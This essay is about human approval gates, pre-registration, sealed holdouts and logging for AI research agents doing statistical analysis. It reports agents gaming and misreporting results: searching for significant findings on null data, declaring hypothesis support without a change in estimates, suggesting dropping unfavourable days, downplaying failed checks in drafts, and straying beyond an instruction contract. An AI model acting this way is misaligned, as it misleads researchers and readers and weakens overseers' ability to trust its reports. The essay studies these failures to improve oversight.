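In the bus study, the 31 schools with false zeros meet both conditions, since most of the estimated effect depends on them and only a phone call can explain the zeros. A person should also decide whether to leave out the pupils who live within walking distance, but that decision fits best at the question gate, along with the rest of the estimand.

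Code can handle most of the work on standard errors. The county abolished fares for all its schools at once, so its 100 schools do not provide 100 independent tests of the policy. The usual rule is to cluster standard errors at the level at which the treatment varies, here the county. An automatic check could apply that rule and flag that two counties are too few for a meaningful p-value.

Gao and Xiao provide some evidence for dividing the work this way. They had an AI model from a second company repeat their assessment of the ten papers, and compared how the two sets of agents rated the same options. The ratings matched for 74 percent of the options about estimation, such as the type of statistical model or the time window, but for only 60 percent of the options about what to measure and whom to include. It seems sensible to send people the choices on which AI models disagree more, although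 agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right.

The exception is three of the ten papers, for which the models chose different significance tests and therefore reached different conclusions. None of Paper H's specifications were significant under one model's preferred test, while 38 percent of the second model's own specifications were significant under another. A pipeline can therefore automate the settled rules of inference, but a statistician should review designs that have no settled rule.

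The first condition creates a practical problem, because finding out how much a fork matters usually means running the analysis both ways, which tempts the reviewer to choose by result. One solution is for the agent to run the options privately and report only the size of the difference. The reviewer would learn that a decision about 31 schools moves the estimate by 0.7 points, but not in which direction. This extends the idea behind the ForkSCOPE viewer. The reviewer could still easily work out the direction in this case, since false zeros make absence look lower. But they would learn which forks deserve their time without being shown the result of each option.

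### Fix one option, rule out the invalid ones, or run them all

The most direct thing a person can do at the gate is to fix one option. This reduces disagreement by construction, whether or not the option is any good. Suppose half of a group of agents analyse the training data with everyone included and get +1, while the other half keep only the employed and get −1.67. The average squared error of their estimates has two parts:

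average squared error = (average estimate − true effect)² + variance of the estimates

The true effect on mean earnings is +1 and the average estimate is −0.33, so the squared bias is 1.78. The variance is also 1.78, which brings the mean squared error to 3.56. If someone at a gate tells every agent to keep only employed people in the sample, all the agents report −1.67. The variance falls to zero, but the mean squared error doubles to 7.11. A reader who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the result more than before.

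Fixing an option works well when the question determines the right one. A regulator who wants to know how much money changes hands needs dollar volume, so there is no reason to have 150 agents each choose a measure. Fixing options can also show how much a written method leaves open. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, which suggests that the unwritten choices had little effect on the result, though the team's specification could still have been wrong.

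Ruling out invalid options requires less knowledge than choosing the best analysis, because the person only has to recognise an analysis that can't answer the question. In Gao and Xiao's assessments, a valid option had to estimate the quantity the paper's claim was about, suit the study's design statistically and not duplicate another option. The validating agents rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, the options they rated invalid included one of the original authors' main choices.

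Whether an option is valid is partly a matter of judgment. The second company's model gave the same rating to only 221 of the 334 options that both assessments covered, although just 17 ratings switched between valid and invalid. Exclusion can also be abused, since someone who dislikes a result can usually think of an objection to the method behind it. Requiring a written reason for each exclusion before any estimate exists makes this harder.

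The remaining possibility is a multiverse analysis. This used to take months of work, but Gao and Xiao's assessments cost a median of $56 per paper, and the immigration specifications in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cost about $100 in total. The estimated effect was negative in 71 percent of these specifications. The middle 95 percent ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader of any one analysis could not have seen how much the result depended on the analyst.

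The same paper proposes a way to place a single result within such a spread, the m-value:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

T is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, and t is the reported result. If only 1 percent of acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m = 0.02. A low m-value means the result is unusual, which is a good reason to ask how the analyst arrived at it, but the result may still be right. If only one analyst in fifty had phoned the schools about their zeros, the correct estimate would have had a very low m-value.

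The reliability of a multiverse also depends on which options it includes. For the training programme, averaging the results from both samples gives −0.33, which has the wrong sign because one of the two analyses should not have been included. Leaving out a needed option can be just as harmful. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were on different trends before the treatment. Gao and Xiao's grid included a control for this, and 10 percent of its specifications survived. The second company's model did not propose that control, and 46 percent of the specifications in its grid survived.

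Running many specifications does not protect against a flaw they share. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications survived, which made the result look fairly robust, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

It therefore makes sense to use all three actions, starting with the exclusions. In the bus study, the person at the gate would first rule out treating the false zeros as real, then fix the population as all pupils in the county. The agent could then run the analysis both ways for each remaining choice, such as whether to count absence through illness. If the estimates are close, nobody has to choose between them. If they are far apart and no one can give a good reason to prefer one, the paper should report the range.

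## Approving a design before the results are seen, and deciding when a search ends

A gate on the design has to come before anyone knows how the design choice affects the results. Ruling out the false zeros in the bus study is the right decision whether or not the person approving it has seen the estimates, but if they have, readers can't tell whether the data problem or the result prompted it.

### Twenty tests and one significant result

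For the eight candidate questions, the chance of at least one false positive was 34 percent. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, meaning that there is no effect to find, it rises to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 100 tests, the chance is over 99 percent.

Twenty specifications run on one dataset are not independent, because they share most of their observations. Correlation lowers the chance of getting any false positive. For normally distributed test statistics, it falls like this:

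| Correlation between each pair of the 20 tests | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 5% |

Every row averages one false positive, because each of the 20 tests still has a 5 percent chance of producing one. At a correlation of 0.9 the false positives cluster, so when any specification is significant, about six of the 20 are. Those six look like a successful robustness check, even though they all reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

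The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need p < 0.0025. This requires knowing how many tests were run. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't restore valid error rates, because the choice of which analyses to correct for depended on the data. Asking for a compelling finding invites a search, so a neutral instruction might produce fewer false positives.

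People could always search this way, but it used to take weeks. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the danger is greatest where a study has many defensible versions and each costs almost nothing to run. Vaccaro's example is anchoring, the tendency of judgments to drift towards a number presented just beforehand. Across 2,430 ways of testing language models for it, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a replication. HLER, at about a dollar a run, makes a similar search affordable in social science.

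Agents may also suggest the search themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from days with unfavourable results.

### When the search may end

Optional stopping means ending a study when the result looks good and otherwise continuing. Suppose free bus travel has no effect on attendance, and the agent reanalyzes all the data so far each time new data arrive, testing for an effect. With five equally spaced tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent. With 20 tests it is about 25 percent, and an agent that can continue forever will eventually get a statistically significant result.

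A rule such as "stop when the data for the summer term are in" avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the result. A budget doesn't help if the agent can still stop at the first favorable result. Early stopping can also be legitimate if the significance threshold accounts for the repeated looks at the data. With five planned looks, requiring p < 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent.

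In the first version of HLER, a reviewing model can request new analyses after each draft, and the loop ends when it requests no further revisions. Most runs took two or three rounds. Zhu and Wang found that the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of ten, and that it requested more robustness checks in the first round of 10 of the 12 completed runs. If the reviewer tends to favor significant results, this loop is a form of optional stopping. The scores can't show whether it does, since a paper can gain points for clearer writing, better checks or a more exciting finding. Setting a cap on the rounds and a list of permitted checks before estimation would reduce the risk.

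### What a design gate should freeze

Pre-commitment becomes a gate when the run cannot open the outcome data until a person has approved a written plan. For the bus study, the plan might fix:

- the estimand, which is still the effect on absence among all the fare-free county's pupils in 2018–19;
- the sample rule, which keeps all 214 schools but excludes any term with an absence rate of exactly zero unless the school confirms it;
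- the model, which is a difference-in-differences comparison of the two counties, with and without absence through illness;
- the stopping rule, which is to estimate those two versions once, when the data for the whole school year are complete.

The plan should also state what would count as support for the hypothesis. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, agents studying immigration and support for the welfare state were told to pick the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's verdicts changed. Its plans also became less explicit, which left more room to decide afterwards how to interpret the numbers. One run loosened its threshold to accept p = 0.10. A gate that fixed only the sample and model would have missed these changes.

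In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI models, researchers report the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, and how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work. The same details belong in a research agent's plan, because different models tend to choose different measures.

The reviewer who approves the plan should see enough to judge it, but not the result. In the bus study, the reviewer could see the list of variables, the number of missing values, and absence in both counties up to summer 2018. The false zeros are harder to handle because they occur in the outcome itself, in the first term of free travel. One solution is to show the reviewer that term's absence rates without the names of the schools or counties. The 31 zeros would still stand out, and a colleague could phone the schools so that the reviewer doesn't learn which county they are in.

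### Proving which came first

A log can show that the plan preceded the estimate, provided nobody can rewrite the log later. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the plan changes the hash, so anyone with the original hash can check whether a copy of the plan has been altered.

A hash doesn't show when a file was written. The preregistration for the third study in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is timestamped 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and the analysis halts if any of the study's scripts differs from its frozen version. But the paper acknowledges that the time appears only in a private repository, so readers who verify the text must still trust the date. Sending the hash to a public registry would let them check the date as well.

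A plan with a reliable date can still come too late if relevant results have already been seen. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, registered some additions before running them but after seeing earlier results on the same items, and it does not claim a confirmatory design for them. The log therefore needs to record when the agent or any person first had access to the relevant results, as well as when the final analysis ran. It is safest for the pipeline to unlock the outcome data only after the registry has confirmed receipt of the plan.

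Setting numerical criteria for success before seeing the results also makes it harder to oversell them. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained a small game-playing model and defined failure, partial success and strong success before opening the test games. The retrained model beat the original, but its decision quality still fell short by more than the 2 points allowed for strong success, so they had to report a partial success.

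### Are HLER's gates a form of pre-registration?

The June 2026 version of HLER has a third gate, where a researcher approves the identification strategy. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, describe the three gates as pre-registration enforced by the software. The researcher cannot see any estimates when choosing the question, or the final estimates when approving the strategy, and publication requires a separate decision. This makes the commitment harder to break than in ordinary pre-registration, which depends on researchers keeping a promise.

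This describes a run that moves straight through the pipeline, but a run can also go back, as in one of Zhu and colleagues' own cases. The agent tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after 2006. At the identification stage, an automatic check showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began (t = −4). Early drafts played this down and treated restricted samples as possible repairs. Over later rounds of review, the problem became a reason to block publication, and the researcher at the last gate declined to approve the study.

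The last gate worked, but the case does not support the comparison with pre-registration, because the agent was already writing drafts while the sample could still change. If one of the restricted samples had passed the check, the researcher would have judged a design that the agent had chosen after seeing results. The check can also reveal the results, because an event study usually estimates the differences before and after a policy in the same regression. The pipeline would have to hide the post-policy estimates.

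Suppose there is no true effect, and a person rejects a design after the estimates are known. The agent then privately runs five sound alternatives and resubmits one only if it is significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The person may judge the new design correctly and still approve a false positive, because the agent selected the design for its result before submitting it.

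HLER's gated runs failed much less often than ungated ones in a 280-run trial, but the trial did not measure their false-positive rate. Zhu and Wang acknowledged in the earlier paper that HLER does not solve the multiple-testing problem, but noted that it logs rejected questions and earlier analyses, so a reader can at least count them.

Under a stricter rule, a rejected design could be revised and still count as confirmatory only if neither the agent nor any person had seen the estimates. Otherwise, the revised design would need new data or an exploratory label. This rule would sometimes penalise an honest repair, such as fixing a coding error that was noticed only because the estimate was absurd. In that case, the report could give the results from both before and after the repair.

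### What registration has done in human research

The best evidence on pre-commitment comes from human researchers, so it applies to agents only by analogy. With a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish based on the question and methods, before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

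Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. However, researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for riskier hypotheses, which may explain some of the gap. The format also combines a frozen plan with a promise to publish whatever the result. A pipeline that freezes the design but lets someone withhold null results at release would lack that promise.

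Registration without a detailed plan seems to achieve much less. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. It looked for an excess of results just past the significance threshold, which is one sign of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting or selecting analyses to get a significant p-value. Pre-registered trials did not differ meaningfully from the others on this measure.

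The pattern was different for trials with a complete pre-analysis plan, a document that sets out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. Among results near the 5 percent significance threshold in pre-registered trials, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when the trial had a plan. Significant results were an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there wasn't. Careful researchers may be more likely to write full plans, so the plans may not account for the whole difference. But the comparison is a good reason to have the person at a design gate approve the actual sample rule and statistical model, rather than a title and a general aim.

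The analogy with trial registration is weakest when the data already exist. Researchers register a trial before its outcomes occur, whereas a research agent often works with data that have been public for years. The model may even have learned the published findings in training.

### A logged search with a sealed holdout

Some searches can't follow a list written in advance, because their purpose is to find a method nobody has thought of. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, shows how to constrain such a search without fixing the final model in advance. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one. An existing method selects some forecasters and pulls their weights towards equality, but it has two settings that are hard to choose in real time. Shin asked an agent to find a rule for choosing those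 settings.

The set-up had four files. An instruction contract stated the goal, rules and budget, and a single script held the method that the agent could edit. A fixed evaluator scored the script, and a log recorded every attempt. The score was the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of the forecast errors, over 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016. The search ran as follows:

1. The agent reads the contract and the log, then edits the script.
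2. The evaluator runs the script, giving it only data from before each forecast date, and returns the score.
3. The agent logs the attempt as an improvement, a failure to improve or a crash.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the new script. Otherwise it restores the previous one.
5. The agent repeats these steps until it has made about 200 attempts.
6. After the search has ended, the researcher scores the final script once on a holdout, a set of data that played no part in the search.

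The agent logs each attempt before it decides whether to keep the script, so an interruption can't erase the record of a failure. Shin also assembled the holdout, which covers 2017 to 2025, only after the search was over, so the agent could not have found it in its working folder.

Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total. In the table, a score of 1 matches the performance of the simple average of all forecasters, and lower scores are better.

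| | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier benchmark: best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the simple average by a wide margin on the search sample, but Run 3 did worse than the average on the holdout. Late in the search, Run 3 had added a second forecasting method. This improved its score on the search sample, but a similar version without the addition did better on the holdout, at 1.020.

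The holdout is too short for a firm ranking. Even Run 2's advantage over the simple average has a p-value of 0.127, and Run 3 scored 0.962 when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources. The large drop in performance from the search sample to the holdout is still a reason for caution about scores from the search itself.

The log also showed how far the agent strayed from its instructions. The contract prohibited combining the existing method with others, but elsewhere encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. Run 2 ended with a ranking of forecasters and a correction for recent errors, which barely resembles a rule for choosing two settings. The evaluator could stop the script from using future data, but it could not check whether a method still belonged to the intended family. A person reading the log could have noticed the change and decided whether to accept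 it.

A holdout loses its value if people use it repeatedly. Suppose ten methods are all as good as the simple average, which scores 1, and chance moves each one's holdout score by a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.92 on average, which looks like an 8 percent improvement but is due to chance. The same happens when a method fails and someone retests it on the holdout after the agent revises it. Shin warns that a holdout used this way becomes part of the search. The person at the gate should therefore control access to the holdout and log every use. The agent may also need to work offline, since it could otherwise download the later data itself.

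This loop suits forecasting because the evaluator can compare each forecast with what happened. A causal study has no such score, and Shin notes that using the p-value as one would amount to automated p-hacking. In the bus study, an agent could still use the loop to search for the model that best predicts absence before September 2018, while the later data stay sealed. That would help choose a model, but it would not reveal the truancy campaign that started at the same time as free travel.

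### Keeping room for exploration

Strict pre-commitment can prevent researchers from learning from their data. Nobody writing a plan for the bus study would have thought of a software change that turns absence rates into zeros. Brodeur and colleagues mention trials in which many participants drop out or few take up the treatment, so the original analysis no longer makes sense. Gunsilius and colleagues add that a complete plan would remove much of the flexibility that makes coding agents useful.

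Separating exploratory from confirmatory runs answers most of this objection. In an exploratory run, the agent can try anything, and its findings count as hypotheses. A confirmatory run then tests one of these hypotheses under a plan fixed beforehand, on data the exploration did not use. With Vaccaro's template, researchers declare in advance which analyses are exploratory and which are confirmatory. Exploration needs few gates until someone wants to present its results as confirmatory.

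Starting a fresh agent does not by itself make a confirmatory run independent of the exploration. Even if the new agent has no memory of the exploration, the plan it receives contains what the first agent learned. If both use the same data, the second will reproduce any chance finding the first one made.

Splitting the data avoids this, but halving the number of independent observations makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, so the study may no longer detect a real but modest effect. In the bus study, splitting the schools would not help much, because both halves would come from the same two counties and share the same truancy campaign. A better test would use another county that later abolished its fares.

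Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct the p-value without splitting the data. After the agent has chosen an analysis, they run its code on many random subsamples and sort them by whether the p-value is at least as low as the one reported. They then restart the agent on subsamples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

p × P(agent chooses this analysis | p-value at least as low) / P(agent chooses this analysis).

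If an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 from an analysis it chooses 30 percent of the time overall, but 60 percent of the time when the result looks that good, correcting for this selection doubles the p-value to 0.06. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, one OpenAI model was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while an Anthropic model made the same choice consistently. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5 percent.

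The method needs many repeated runs, and it works poorly when the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. It also assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing the data, because a program can rerun the agent on a new subsample but not a person who saw a disappointing estimate and asked for a different sample. Human feedback based on results therefore invalidates the correction, but approving the instructions before the agent sees any data does not.

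## Approving the claims and releasing the study

At the last gate, everyone involved can already see the results, so it is too late for pre-commitment. The reviewer can still correct the manuscript's claims, narrow the population they cover, and decide whether to release the study.

Suppose someone has removed the false zeros from the bus study and the estimate is now −0.2 percentage points, but the manuscript still concludes that free public transport improves education. The reviewer can correct this in a few minutes, without new analysis, by writing instead that absence fell by 0.2 points more in the fare-free county than in its neighbour. But separating the effect of free travel from that of the truancy campaign would take data from another county. If the design is bad or the evidence is missing, the reviewer can only weaken the claim, send the study back to an earlier stage or withhold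 it.

### When the estimates hold still and the verdict moves

The best reason to check claims separately from numbers is an immigration experiment in which Claude Code's verdicts changed while its estimates barely moved. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three sets of instructions. Every run tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had analysed in an earlier project. The agent wrote a plan, ran the analysis and chose a verdict on the hypothesis: support, lack of support or not testable.

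With neutral instructions, the agents got results close to those of the human teams. Most confidence intervals in all three groups included zero, and 8 of 72 human teams had concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Instructions | Claude Code runs finding support | Codex runs finding support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Told to believe that immigration reduces support | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
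| Told to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The induced belief changed which methods the agents used, but not what they found. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and the small rise in verdicts of support could easily be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

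The instruction to select supporting results had a very different effect on Claude Code. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19 to 26 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Yet it now declared support for the hypothesis in nearly every run. A reviewer who checked only the regression tables would have missed the problem.

Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change to missing decision rules. Under this instruction, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because at least six of the eight runs with a rule also found support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under neutral instructions. A written rule apparently has little effect unless somebody applies it. If the plan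 requires four of six estimates to be negative with p < 0.05, code can count the estimates that qualify at the last gate. A person then needs to step in only when the count and the verdict disagree.

The large shift occurred in one agent on one topic, after an instruction that openly asked for selection. The human teams received no such instruction, so they may be just as easy to steer. Even without one, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

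### What the manuscript leaves out

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that an assigned belief did move the estimates. Each agent fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report. Agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. Alizadeh and colleagues instead averaged all of a run's estimates, which dilutes the effect of picking one and may explain part of the disagreement. The gap also depended on the model. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, they found a similar gap with the original model, Sonnet 4.6, but none with the newer Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

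The newer models can still select for statistical significance. Gunsilius and colleagues, posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although its client would presumably have preferred a positive one. On random subsets of the countries, it chose the same analysis 79 times out of 500 when the p-value was at least as low as the original, and 32 times out of 500 when it was higher. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant at the 5% level, but a reviewer whose manuscript mentions only the chosen outcome would have no reason to ask for the correction.

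Even expert reviewers can miss bias that comes from choosing among many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reviewers with PhD-level statistical training read summaries of 40 of the persona-driven analyses, with about as much detail as a published paper. For 31 of the 40, at least two of three reviewers found no major error. They may well have been right, because each analysis could be defensible on its own. The bias came partly from choosing among 100 analyses, and each summary described only one of them.

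The reviewer at the last gate therefore needs the log of everything the agent ran, or at least the number of analyses and the spread of their results. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* similarly argues that a fixed list of robustness checks is weaker evidence when tests take little effort to run, so journals should require more disclosure as an author's capacity to search grows.

The log should also include the user's messages to the agent. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, some users asked a company's agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Another user asked it to find valid reasons to drop a date that kept the result from being significant. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests. It also seems wise to have someone other than the person who made the requests decide whether to release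 the study.

The code also has to come with the manuscript. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published immigration study. With only the methods text, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69 percent of them and Codex for 78 percent, but they almost never matched the exact figures. With the original code, both reproduced the results almost perfectly. Much of the difference came from four choices about the sample and coding that appeared in neither the paper nor its supplement.

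### Two insurance studies in HLER

Zhu and colleagues describe two HLER runs in which the design could not support a causal claim. A person stopped one run, and the system reworded the claim in the other.

The first is the study of rural health insurance and inflammation that failed its parallel trends check. It passed the question gate because the question mattered and the outcome, a protein measured in the blood, was objective. At the identification stage, the automatic check showed that rural and urban residents had been diverging before the scheme began. HLER has a human gate at that stage, and the run went on to produce drafts, so someone must have allowed it to continue, though Zhu and colleagues don't explain why.

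The last gate prevented the release of a false causal claim, but the evidence for refusing it was already available at the previous gate. The delay cost little money, but it made the final decision depend on the failed check remaining visible through several rewrites. The early drafts understated the failure, so a researcher who read only one of them might have taken it for a minor limitation.

The second study used a survey of older Chinese adults to test whether medical insurance for urban employees increases outpatient care. The agent chose double machine learning, which predicts both insurance coverage and outpatient care from the other variables, then measures how the unexplained parts of the two are related. The agent also compared each person with themselves at other times.

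None of this dealt with the main problem, which is that people tended to gain this coverage around retirement, and bad health can bring retirement forward. Someone who falls ill may retire, become insured and see a doctor more often, even if the insurance itself has no effect.

Early drafts said that insurance had increased the use of care. Later drafts described the result as only marginally significant and possibly explained by illness. The final manuscript described an association within individuals and made much weaker policy claims. Zhu and colleagues credit these changes to the system's review process rather than to a person, so AI reviewers can evidently perform some of the checks meant for the last human gate.

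Whether rewording is enough depends on what readers need. An insurer forecasting its costs can use the fact that spending rises when people gain coverage, whatever the reason, but a government that wants to know what expanding coverage would do can't. The estimand has changed, so the study should return to the question gate, where someone can decide whether the weaker question is worth a paper. Rewording would not have saved the inflammation study, because readers would learn almost nothing about insurance from the finding that rural and urban residents were already diverging before the scheme.

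### How many released findings are false

A sound design can still produce a false finding by chance. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines 1,000 tests, of which 100 concern real effects. With 80 percent power, the tests detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At a 5 percent significance level, 45 of the 900 tests with no real effect are also significant. So 45 of the 125 significant findings, or 36 percent, are false.

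Now add a release gate. Suppose the reviewer blocks half the false findings and a tenth of the true ones.

| | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the gate | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Withheld | 8 | 22.5 | 74% |
| Released | 72 | 22.5 | 24% |

The gate helps, but almost a quarter of the released findings are still false. To reduce that to 5 percent without blocking more true findings, the reviewer would have to block about 92 percent of the false ones. That is hard when a false finding comes from bad luck in a well-designed study, because there is no mistake to find.

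The 36 percent depends heavily on assuming that only a tenth of the tested effects are real. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a reply to Colquhoun, calculates that if at least 55 percent are real, no more than about 5 percent of significant findings are false, even without a gate. The share of tested effects that are real is probably lower for an agent that tests every question a dataset allows than for a researcher who tests a few promising ones, though nobody knows the true share for either.

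Searching for a significant result makes the problem much worse. If an agent tries five independent analyses of each question and reports any significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 23 percent, which gives about 204 false findings from the 900 questions with no effect. Even if the search also found all 100 real effects, two-thirds of the significant findings would be false. In this example, preventing the search lowers the false share from 67 to 36 percent, a larger reduction than the release gate achieves afterwards.

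### The trouble with approving what is interesting

In the first version of HLER, Zhu and Wang have the researcher at the publication gate decide whether a paper is "sufficiently credible and interesting". Credibility is a sensible test at this point, but whether a paper is interesting often depends on its result, so selecting for interest distorts the published record even if every study is sound.

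Suppose 20 agents study whether free bus travel changes attendance, each in a different pair of counties, and it has no effect in any of them. On average, one agent will find a significant effect by chance. If reviewers release all 20 studies, readers will see that result alongside 19 that found nothing. If they release only the interesting one, readers will see a single well-executed study reporting that free travel changes attendance.

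The same filter exaggerates real effects. Colquhoun simulated experiments with a true difference of 1 between two groups of 16. Among the significant results, the average difference was 1.14, because experiments that overestimated the effect by chance were more likely to reach significance. The exaggeration is greater in studies with less statistical power. If free travel really cut absence by 0.3 points and the standard error was also 0.3, about 17 percent of studies would find a significant reduction, and those would report an average cut of about 0.75 points.

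A preference for surprising results makes the problem worse, since a result is usually surprising because it seemed unlikely beforehand. If only 1 percent of the tested effects are real, the same calculation gives 8 true findings and 49.5 false ones per 1,000 tests, so 86 percent of the findings are false.

Judging interest makes more sense at the question gate, before anyone knows the answer. At release, the reviewer should ask whether the evidence supports the claims. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a paper on what journals certify when AI makes papers easy to produce, similarly recommends that reviewers assess validity and significance separately, and record technical failure and limited contribution as different reasons for rejection.

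A sound, dull result doesn't need a full paper. A page with the question, the plan, the estimate and a link to the code would keep it in the record without asking anyone to read 7,000 words. Length matters because readers have limited time, and Zhu and Wang themselves worry that machine-written manuscripts could flood journals and preprint servers.

### Keeping a record of withheld studies

HLER documents each refusal, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in one, even though their trial counted a justified refusal as a success. The public repository holds "a curated selection" of HLER's papers, so readers can't tell how many other studies researchers withheld, or whether they withheld them because the designs failed or because the results were dull.

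Leaving failures unpublished used to make some sense. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that finding an old failure once took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this because they make it easy to search and summarise large numbers of failures. An agent about to propose the inflammation study could look up the earlier attempt and learn that rural and urban residents had been on different trends.

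A skewed record is also a bigger problem for research agents. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that they inherit the publication bias of the literature they draw on, and that the output of one stage becomes the input to the next. If people release only the agents' positive results, later agents will start from an even more one-sided literature.

A useful record of a withheld study would include the approved question and plan, the estimate with its confidence interval, the code, the gate where the study stopped, and the reason it stopped. The reason matters most because others need it to decide whether to use the estimate. If the study was sound but dull, they can include its estimate when they combine results across studies. If the design failed, the record should state the flaw first, or someone may combine a biased estimate with good ones. Where the data are confidential, the pipeline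 can still publish how many studies people withheld and why.

In the example with 125 significant findings, about a quarter of the withheld findings were true, and no one could recover any of them without looking at the record again. The pipeline should create each entry in that record when a person approves the question, because someone who has just rejected a disappointing result has little reason to start writing it up.

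## Letting the agent decide when to ask

A fixed gate stops every run at the same point, even when there is nothing to decide. Alternatively, the agent, or a program that monitors it, can pause the run when a choice seems to need a person. This could save the reviewer a lot of time, but only if the pauses come at the right moments. Four designs from 2026 work this way to some degree, but no published test compares any of them with fixed gates alone.

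### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a choice is wrong, d the chance that the person notices if it is, L the hours lost if the mistake stands, and c the hours that the pause costs. Pausing pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a choice has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a mistake would waste 20 hours, and a pause for review takes half an hour. If the reviewer would notice a mistake half the time, the pause saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 hour on average, more than it takes. If the reviewer would notice only one mistake in five, it saves 0.4 hours, less than it takes. The pause breaks even when the reviewer's chance of noticing a mistake, d, is 0.25.

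The rule does not account for the chance that the reviewer overturns a sound choice. Hours are also a poor measure of the harm from a false finding that other people use, so L should be much larger for mistakes that could still be present at release.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a proposal for researchers who work with AI, keeps four decision gates but varies how closely the researcher examines each decision, depending on its consequences, how easy it is to reverse, and how well the researcher knows the field. The first two factors correspond to L, while knowledge of the field mostly affects d. Closer examination raises both d and c.

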